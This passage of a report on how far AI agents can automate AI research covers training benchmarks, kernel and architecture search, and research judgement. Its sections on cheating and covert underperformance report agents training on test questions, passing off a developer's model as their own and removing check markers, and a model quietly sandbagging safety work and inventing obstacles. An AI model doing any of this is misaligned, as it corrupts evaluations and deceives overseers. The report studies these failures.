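Gao and colleagues also tried different ways of selecting the sessions and tested the resulting agents on a shorter version of the benchmark, where a base model scores 0 and an official version of the model scores 100. An agent trained on sessions that avoided the known mistakes, regardless of their result, scored 30.7. One trained on sessions that improved the model, regardless of method, scored 26.1. With both filters, the agent scored 53.3. The score alone was a poor guide to which sessions were worth imitating, perhaps because an agent can get a good result by luck. People still had to define good practice, but only once.

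The method is limited by how well the leading models do on the practice tasks. They rarely improved anything in the tasks on difficult maths, and as a result, few of those sessions passed the filter. The new agent had few examples to imitate and scored zero on competition maths in the shorter benchmark.

The open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4 in Gao and colleagues' tests, higher than any of the official results listed above. All the agents in these tests had extra instructions and pre-downloaded datasets, but this help may not explain much of the difference, since GPT-5.5 scored almost the same as it had officially. In ten of its 28 pairings, DeepSeek's model used a larger model as a teacher for the small model it was training. The rules allow this, and Rank and colleagues had predicted that agents would need such methods to score above 30. Gao and colleagues warn that it may raise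 scores through a relatively simple strategy.

### How fair is the test?

DatologyAI, which built CurateBench as an alternative, criticizes PostTrainBench for three reasons. Agents train a separate model for each test, whereas a developer normally trains one model on a mixture of data and has to watch for gains in one subject that cause losses in another. Agents also start with an empty computer and often spend more than a quarter of their processor time setting up software. Finally, agents may change the method, the parameters, the amount of training and the data all at once, so nobody can tell which change produced a good result.

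How much these points matter depends on what a test is meant to measure. DatologyAI wanted to measure choices about data, so an open-ended test was unsuitable. A test of whether an agent can run a training job must let the agent choose its method, and getting the software to work is part of that job. But a large company already has working software, so its agents could spend more of their time on research than PostTrainBench allows.

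The separate models are a more serious problem, because a good score doesn't show whether an agent can balance several goals. CurateBench, which uses one model for four tests, provides some evidence that agents can. DatologyAI's best agent run on SmolLM3-3B beat the official version by three points, using about 1/200 as much text after base training. However, the official version was built for many uses that those four tests don't cover.

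### Building a reinforcement learning pipeline

Nearly every agent in PostTrainBench relied on supervised fine-tuning. Only agents running Claude models used reinforcement learning, and always after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Agents wrote as many as ten versions of a training script, but they mostly changed the data and parameters and kept the same method. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in agents that chose data.

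Fine-tuning is a sensible first choice in a ten-hour contest because it is simpler than reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can add to what fine-tuning achieves, as it did in medical coding, so an agent that rarely tries it will miss some gains.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning directly in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, with six tasks at three levels. At the first level, the agent builds a program that trains a model on fixed questions and scores its answers by a rule. At the second, a judge scores the answers, according to the revised paper. At the third, the model has to act in a simulated setting. The agent's program must run the model, record each action and its result, update the model and collect new attempts from the updated version. The software that generates attempts and the software that learns from them have to work together throughout, as in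 the case of the missing code for attention sinks.

The best result came from ALFWorld, a text game in which a model carries out household tasks. One agent fine-tuned the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning on fresh attempts, and the score rose from about 5 to 93 out of 100. On DeepSearchQA, which tests research on the web, the gain was only 2.75 points, small enough to be noise. Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts produced the best final model only on ALFWorld; on every other task, supervised methods did better within the time and computing power allowed.

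Results depended heavily on the choice of language model. In one harness, swapping the model changed the improvement on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points. Results also varied a lot between runs, and *Agent^2 RL-Bench* concludes that stable reinforcement learning by agents remains rare. These experiments date from the first half of 2026 and used older models, so agents may be more reliable now. The experiments show that an agent can occasionally build the entire pipeline, but not that it can do so consistently.

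### Using more time

In 2024, the best evidence on how time limits affect agents' performance came from METR's *RE-Bench*, which compared agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine learning tasks. The agents worked fast but soon ran out of useful things to try. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent.

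Some agents in PostTrainBench had a similar problem. Opus 4.5 made little progress after five hours, and Sonnet 4.5 usually stopped within two or three hours, although it had ten. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped it because many agents finished before the tenth hour. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, however, was still improving at ten hours.

By August 2026, a better harness had partly solved this. DatologyAI reports that all twelve of its DataSmith runs were still improving in the last quarter of the run. Nobody timed people on the same tasks in either experiment, so the results don't show whether experts would still overtake agents if both had a week.

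### Cheating on the test

An agent that chooses its own data and method can cheat. Rank and colleagues had a language model check the code from each run for training on test questions or using a forbidden model. If it found either, the run received the base model's score.

In one group of agents added later, the judge flagged 23 runs by five agents for using test material. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them, about 14% of its 84 runs, and eight of those 12 were on the programming test. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

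The most common method was to download the test and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times so the model would memorise them. Other agents copied test questions into examples that they labelled as synthetic. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in programming problems but left the problems and answers unchanged.

Some agents used the test less directly. Opus 4.6 looked up which tool-use questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at them. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for health advice and wrote examples to fit them. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the programming test. An agent or a human researcher could easily use such a dataset by accident.

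Agents also engaged in other forms of reward hacking. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that the rules prohibited it from generating training data through OpenAI's paid service, but did so about four and a half hours later, possibly because the rule had dropped out of its working memory. The same agent trained three of the four base models on the tool-use test. The website hosting that test labels the questions as training data, so this may have been a mistake. The agent's record of 89% on that test is valid only if the judge caught every such case.

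Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That pattern depends heavily on one agent, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags and Kimi K2.5 cheated on four different tests with a much lower score. Some agents were easy to catch because of comments they left in their code, one of which described the agent's examples as an exact copy of a numbered test question. The judge would be less likely to notice an agent that cheated without leaving such comments.

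A company can prevent much of this by keeping the final test where the agent cannot read it. For instance, a hospital could hold back the records of its most recent patients and have someone else run the trained model on them. This would show whether the model had memorised old cases, but it would not reveal errors in the recorded codes.

### Doing less without saying so

A hidden test is also a poor defence against an agent that doesn't try. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and changed only how it described their purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented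 as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The researchers would then at least have known to find another way. Instead, they received poor work that looked like an honest attempt, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause.

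Earlier tests were more reassuring. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Both findings can be true, since a model can follow the rules and still do less than it could. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, also reported that GPT-6 Astra can recognise when someone is testing it, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

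Holding back matters for any step that companies hand over to agents because its results can be scored. A fresh test can reveal when cheating has made a score too high, but when an agent holds back, the company may blame the low score on a hard problem or bad data. OpenAI found the gap by comparing results on the same kind of work described in two ways. A company could run a similar comparison, or give the task to a different model and see whether it gets further. Both checks require extra training runs, and the second fails if the two models hold back for the same reason.

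### From small models to frontier runs

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train models far larger than those in PostTrainBench, on many thousands of processors at once. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that ten hours on a single processor doesn't reflect how long real training takes or how developers spread it across machines. Gao and colleagues trained agents to improve smaller models and have not yet had an agent train its own successor.

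The most important difference is probably how much a failed attempt costs. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made 586 training attempts across the 28 pairings, about 21 per pairing, and only 19% of them brought an improvement. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed about seven per pairing, and nearly half of them helped. This kind of trial and error is practical when ten hours of processor time costs at most $30, but a company can't repeat a run that costs many millions of dollars 21 times and keep the best result.

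Large runs also fail in ways that small ones don't. A processor may break down in the third week, or a fault may appear only when thousands of machines exchange results. If the error suddenly rises, someone has to decide whether to wait for it to fall or go back to an earlier copy of the model and lose several days of work, a decision that no agent in PostTrainBench faced.

Human researchers also learn about large models by running many small experiments rather than repeating full-sized runs. They use the results to estimate what will happen at a larger size and then commit to a plan, so an agent that is good at small runs can already do much of the work behind a frontier model. Claude diagnosed the fault that was crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, which suggests that some skills carry over to large systems. It is still uncertain whether agents can tell which small results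 will hold at a larger size.

An AI company could test whether agents can train models as well as experienced engineers by giving both the same budget for small experiments. Each side would write one plan for training a model and predict its scores at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the computing power of those experiments. The company would then carry out each plan once at every size and test the models on a wide range of tasks that neither side had seen. If the agents matched the engineers on small models but fell behind on larger ones, their skill would depend on repeating experiments at low cost. Accurate predictions would matter almost as much as high scores, because a company needs to know how well a model will perform before paying to train it.

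The largest of those runs would be very expensive. A much cheaper test would use logs from finished large runs, including some that failed. Researchers would show an agent the log up to a certain hour and ask whether to continue, change something or go back to an earlier checkpoint. They would then compare its answer with what the engineers did and what happened next. Researchers could learn whether an agent notices a failing run before or after people do, but not how a run would have gone if the engineers had chosen differently.

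## Can agents design model components and whole systems?

The agents in PostTrainBench started from finished base models, so people had already chosen the architecture and written the code that runs it. Agents can now do some of this work. They are very good at speeding up low-level code, and they can improve the architecture of small models, mostly by using published ideas. There is much less evidence that they can design a whole product, because people set the goal and supplied the scoring method in nearly every experiment.

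### Faster low-level code

A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Training a model runs the same kernels so many times that even a small speedup is valuable. A new kernel is also easy to check, because it has to give the same answers as the old one in less time.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, looks for such improvements through a process that resembles breeding. In the summary that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give, a human defines the "What?" and the system figures out the "How?". An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

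1. It picks an earlier program from a database, along with others that may provide inspiration.
2. It writes a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and any background from the engineer.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one occasionally supplies better ones.
4. Software makes the changes and scores the new program. It can begin with small tests, so that bad programs fail early.
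5. The new program goes into the database with its score.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, since an unusual program may lead to a better one later. Scoring a program can take seconds or about 100 hours of computing. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of suggestions from a language model, while FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, could change only 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions.

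Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve agent found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google had already used the rule for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also made one of the kernels behind Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. Optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

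A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google regularly used the system to design its next AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. DeepMind chose these examples to promote AlphaEvolve and doesn't say how many projects failed. But Google uses the results in its own business, which is better evidence than a benchmark score.

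Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

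Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against expecting the same gain in a real training run. Google's engineers were pleased with a 23% gain on a kernel that experts had already worked on. Comparing Claude with a person is more useful than looking at the speedup alone, although Anthropic gives no figure for what the researcher could achieve in a week. Within a year, Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it. This supports the view that agents take over skills whose results are easy to check.

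### What architecture search taught

Researchers have been trying to automate the design of model architectures for about a decade. In neural architecture search, a program trains many candidate designs and keeps the best. The earliest versions needed thousands of days of processor time. Later ones cut this to a few days by sharing weights between designs, so the program didn't have to train each one from scratch.

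People still defined the search space, the set of designs the program could choose from. They usually fixed the overall plan of the network, which repeated a small block called a cell many times. The program chose only how to connect the parts of a cell and which operation to use on each connection.

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared leading methods of searching for model designs with choosing designs at random. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images that a model has to classify, a random search that stopped training weak designs early had a best error rate of 2.85%, compared with the 2.89% reported for ENAS, a leading search method. Another version of random search, in which the candidate designs shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training), averaged 2.85%, slightly worse than the 2.76% reported for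 DARTS, another leading method. On a test of predicting text, this version did slightly better than DARTS.

A likely reason is that people had designed the DARTS search space so well that almost any choice within it worked, which left the program little to find. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 214 random designs from that space, and accuracy ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%. When they replaced the available operations with a deliberately poor set, average accuracy changed by only 0.18 points, while better training techniques added more than three points.

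*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that *k* random tries should find a design in about the top 100/*k* per cent, so 100 tries should reach the top 1%. When nearly every design in a search space is good, a design in the top 1% is excellent, which makes random choice hard to beat. These results show that an impressive design may owe more to the people who chose the options than to the program that searched them. Automated design could still be useful in large search spaces, where random search does less well.

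### An agent that rewrites the training code

A language model doesn't need a list of options, because it can write new code. In Karpathy's *autoresearch* experiment in March 2026, an agent could edit a single file containing a model's architecture and training program, but not the data or the evaluation. After each change, the agent trained the model for five minutes and measured how well it predicted unseen text (Karpathy, 2026). It kept the change if the result improved and discarded it otherwise. The person edited only a page of instructions in ordinary language.

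*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. This success rate of about 3% matters little when each attempt takes five minutes. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a 12-layer model, but its changes also cut the time a larger, 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 11%.

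Critics told Karpathy that companies had used automated search for years. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The agent did have more freedom. But in achierius and karpathy (2026), an exchange on the forum Hacker News, a commenter asked for examples that went beyond tuning settings. Karpathy gave examples from a second round, which cut the time further to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agent then added two pieces of architecture, a "smear gate" and a "backout" connection.

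*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists both among the improvements that contestants had already made. So a person told the agent where to look, and the agent found useful ideas there, turned them into working code and tested them. That skill is valuable, but it differs from inventing an architecture.

### How much invention does progress need?

The same contest shows that human researchers borrow most of their improvements too. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, making it about 31 times as fast. METR (2026) sorted the records by where each idea came from, with help from Claude Code:

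| Where the idea came from | Contribution to the speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0 times |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6 times |

These factors multiply, so an agent that only borrowed and adapted ideas could in principle have made training about 20 times as fast. But it would have depended on other people continuing to publish new ideas, and invented ideas became more common as the contest went on.

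Four of the records credit an AI agent along with a person. None contained what METR considers a deep idea, but many recent human records didn't either, and four is too few for a fair comparison. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran a much larger trial for two weeks in spring 2026. Codex and Claude Code competed in a version of the contest where they could change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) and some related settings. Over about 10,000 runs, Claude Code reduced the number of training steps to 2,930, below a human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents were very good at testing settings and combining published methods. But in a separate round where every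 idea had to be new, neither agent could improve on the starting point.

The agents also kept adding methods and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. Removing some methods and retuning the rest improved Claude Code's record by about 20 steps. The agents rejected some new optimizers too early because they had not first adjusted basic settings such as the learning rate. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or stop an agent from focusing too much on one method.

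Prime Intellect calls its results a lower bound, and progress has continued. In June, *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, 2026) announced that a single system from the company Recursive_SI had achieved the best results on Karpathy's project, the training contest and a set of kernel benchmarks, without special adaptation for any of them.

### From small models to large ones

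An AI company can use a new architecture only if it still works in a large model. In the training contest, a human contestant invented the optimizer Muon for a model with 124 million parameters, and it later helped to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two of the leading open models. No agent in the contest has yet produced an idea that went on to be used in models like these.

An experiment with activation functions shows why a good result on a small model can mislead. An activation function is a simple formula that a network applies to numbers as they pass through it, which lets the network learn relationships more complicated than a straight line. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to invent new ones. The system scored each function by training tiny networks on artificial data and testing them outside the range of that data.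 For example, a network might learn a curve between 0 and 0.5 and then have to predict it between 0.5 and 1.

The researchers then tried the best functions on standard tasks, including recognising photographs, predicting the properties of molecules and carrying out the steps of an algorithm. The "turbulent" function had by far the lowest error on the artificial data, at 29.8 thousandths, compared with 93.1 for ReLU, the standard function that AlphaEvolve started from. But it did badly on all the new tasks. A simpler function had an error of 68.7 on the artificial data and did best overall on the real tasks:

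GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x) × (1 + sin(πx) ÷ 2πx)

GELU is a well-known function that AlphaEvolve often rediscovered during the search, and the second factor adds a small wave to it.

The turbulent function failed because it used statistics from the whole group of examples the network was processing, and these reflected peculiarities of the artificial data. It had the highest score, so anyone selecting by score alone would have chosen it. Vitvitskyi and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing several candidates on real tasks, and a script could do the same. For a frontier language model, though, a company could afford to test only a few candidates this way.

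Karpathy expects AI companies to solve this by having many agents tune small models and then moving the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. He calls this "just engineering", although his own agent worked with only 630 lines of code. The clearest evidence that agents can design architectures would be several competing companies adopting an agent's new idea in their largest models, as happened with the human-designed optimizer Muon.

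### Agents that design other agents

A harness is also a program, so an agent can rewrite it. Hu, Lu and Clune tried this in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). A language model writes a new agent as code, tests it on a set of questions and saves it in an archive with its score. It reads the archive before writing the next agent. The resulting agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 points in maths.

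*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) went further by having a coding agent edit its own harness. The system is named after a theoretical machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but it instead tests changes on programming tasks. Its success rate at fixing real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model inside it stayed the same. Its changes included better tools for editing files.

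Editing a harness is a programming task, so a coding agent that gets better at fixing bugs will probably also get better at improving itself. A medical coding agent doesn't have this advantage, because choosing better diagnosis codes doesn't make it a better programmer. A separate coding agent would have to improve the medical agent's harness, and it would need a score to guide its changes.

High scores can be misleading here as well. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agent from making up results from tools it had never used, but one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

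Prime Intellect's trial also tested whether an agent could write instructions for other agents, since Claude wrote almost all of the first harness. The agents thought their goal was to beat 3,500 steps, although the instructions told them to keep improving on each new record, and a person had to correct them. DataSmith did better with a more elaborate harness, but people had largely designed the process it followed.

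### What a score leaves out of a product

Designing a whole product includes deciding which components it needs. Suppose a hospital gives an agent its old records and asks for the medical coding system with the highest F1. The agent could reasonably train a single model that reads a note and writes the codes. An experienced product team might add a search tool, a way to contact doctors and a screen where coders can check the evidence. Both systems could get the same F1 on the old records, but the hospital might be able to use only the team's.

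| What the hospital needs | What the design has to include | Why F1 on old records misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors clarify vague terms such as "urosepsis" | A way to send a question and hold the claim until the doctor replies | Nobody can answer a question about an old note |
| Codes stay up to date | A way to look up the current edition | Old notes don't use this year's new codes |
| Staff can justify a claim to an auditor | A record of the evidence for each code | F1 checks only the codes |
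| The hospital limits the legal risk of overcoding | Human review of doubtful codes that would raise the bill | F1 counts an extra code and a missing code equally |

The first requirement could even lower F1, because a system that stops to ask what "urosepsis" meant submits no code for that note, while a guess would sometimes match the record. An agent trying only to raise F1 would therefore have a reason to remove the component that asks.

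Engineers can turn most of these needs into tests once somebody has thought of them. For example, they could give the system 50 vague notes and count how often it asks the doctor. AlphaEvolve can already work towards several scores at once, and a language model can grade qualities that are hard to define precisely, such as the simplicity of a program. But the hospital still has to decide how much each score matters, for example whether more accurate codes are worth a three-day delay in payment.

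Finding the requirements can take a long time even in mathematics, where a goal is usually much clearer than in a hospital. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. In science more generally, many details of an experiment become clear only once the first results arrive. A team therefore can't always write down every requirement before it starts. A hospital, for example, might not realise it needs a record of the evidence until an auditor asks for one.

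An agent may be able to find the requirements too. The official coding guidelines are public, and an agent that read them would learn that coders have to ask doctors about "urosepsis". It could also interview the staff, show them an early version and ask what was missing. Much of what it needed would be relational knowledge. The experiments with AlphaEvolve and autoresearch don't show whether agents can find requirements well, because people had written the scoring function before the search began.

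A fair test would separate finding the requirements from designing a system that meets them. Staff at several hospitals would each list everything their coding system had to do. Researchers would then ask agents and experienced product teams to build the system from the same records, with the same budget and access to staff. Half the agents and half the teams would get the list, while the others would get only the general goal. Each system would run alongside the hospital's coders for six months, including the switch to a new edition of the codes. Coders, doctors and billing staff would judge the results without knowing who built each system.

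If agents without the list matched the teams, they could design a specialist product from a general goal. If they matched the teams only with the list, people would still have to work out what the product was for, but could leave the design to agents. If they did worse than the teams even with the list, they would lack design skills, such as deciding how to divide the work among components.

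## Can agents decide which experiments are worth running?

The agents in Prime Intellect's trial could afford about 10,000 runs, so a poor idea cost them little. Researchers who work on large models can try far fewer ideas, and they need to know which ones deserve the computing power. This research judgement covers three skills that need separate tests:

- choosing the next experiment when somebody has already set the goal
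- judging a proposal before anyone has a result
- choosing the goal.

Agents now beat recruited experts at choosing experiments on small problems with a clear score. They are worse than experienced researchers at judging proposals, and there is very little evidence on whether they can choose goals.

### Choosing the next experiment

Most tests of research agents measure judgement and programming together, so an agent with a good idea may still fail because it can't make the idea work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test describes each experiment in words and interprets the result, while a second agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor and last up to 120 hours in total. The eight tasks include choosing data for a base model, fine-tuning, and predicting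 people's preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details private so that no model can learn the answers in training.

The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for it.

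The main measure is how much computing a model saves compared with that expert:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours ÷ model's computing hours, to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker one's final score. They count all 40 hours for the weaker attempt, and only the hours needed to reach that score for the stronger one. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model never reaches that score, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

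Each model makes six attempts at every task. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so that results of 4 and 0.25 average to 1. Comparing models directly with the expert ignores anything a model achieves beyond the expert's final score, so they measure the newest models against Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units.

| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier | 95% range |
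|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 is probably better than the experts at this, but the size of its lead is uncertain because multipliers vary enormously between tasks. The trend is clearer, with the best models' multiplier doubling about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since.

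Final results have improved much more slowly. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's scores 1, models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Reaching an expert's result in half the time is valuable when computing is scarce, but it doesn't produce a much better solution. The models also cost far less than experts. An attempt costs $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, so a company could spend more on each model attempt and perhaps get better results.

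The experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at knowing which results to trust. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a score changed when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check a result.

Neither the models nor the experts came up with anything fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature, and it found no new components. The experts' submissions had none either. Of those, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified one. Forty hours may be too short to invent a new method. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that agents can adapt known ideas efficiently, even though agents on Curation-Bench kept searching close to their first success.

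A clear score helps agents a great deal. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its prediction of the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score badly. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores. Still, a drop of this size is what we would expect if agents depend on a clear score.

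### Correcting a researcher's wrong turn

Anthropic tested models on 129 research detours, which covered less tidy work, such as finding out why a model had done badly on a benchmark. A Claude judge preferred the best model's next step 64% of the time.

The way Anthropic chose these moments favours the models. If a researcher and a model each independently pick a good next step 80% of the time, the model will have a better suggestion in 80% of the moments when the researcher picked badly, even though the two are equally good.

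The models' win rate of about 20% at moments when the researcher had chosen well gives a rough way to correct for this. If that figure also holds for the best model, and *d* is the share of all decisions that are detours, the model's suggestion wins

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of the time. This exceeds one half only if *d* is above about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions before the model's suggestions usually beat theirs.

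The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. With a sample of that size, chance could move each figure by about eight points, so the models have probably improved, but the exact amount is uncertain.

### Nine agents on one safety problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), let agents run a whole research project at Anthropic once people had chosen the problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To study this, researchers have a small, weak model label examples for training a larger one. The labels contain many mistakes, and the aim is to make the larger model as good as if they had all been correct. The score is

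gap recovered = (larger model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% of it in five days for about $18,000.

The contest was uneven because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own and worked for a combined 800 hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by training the same model from many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

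Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on other data. The better one worked on both maths and programming, but the other worked only on maths. They also used Anthropic's own training systems to test a method on Claude Sonnet 4. It had recovered 78% of the gap between the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, which could easily be noise. The researchers suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's own preferences, which the method relies on. But they also say the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they started with.

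Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different rough direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training a model on its own answers. They also progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. But in earlier trials, the agents did worse with more detailed guidance that made them follow a fixed sequence of steps or start from a list of specific ideas.

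Some of the agents' best results came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues suggest that if a good direction is simply one that produces good results, research may need variety more than taste. That argument is reasonable when each training run takes less than two hours and nine agents can try many directions, but it doesn't help a team that can do only three large runs and has to choose them well.

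*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Agents found training methods that significantly reduced all ten on public benchmarks. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training, and left work on production-quality models for later.

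### Judging proposals before any result exists

A research manager often has to choose between proposals without trying any of them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to questions based mostly on real ones. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

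Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of those.

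Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Most other models were close to 50%, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at other work. With so few pairs, each score could be wrong by about ten points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, so too little reasoning may have caused some of its errors.

Another part was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got most of the other 18 wrong. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those 18 pairs, the models improved by an average of 17 points. A developer could probably correct this bias, which would close a good part of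 the gap with people.

No model could reach 100% on this test, because the researchers' answers are noisy. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.77 when *q* is about 0.87. A model that always chose the better proposal would therefore score about 87%.

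TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will work. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a case where experts rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

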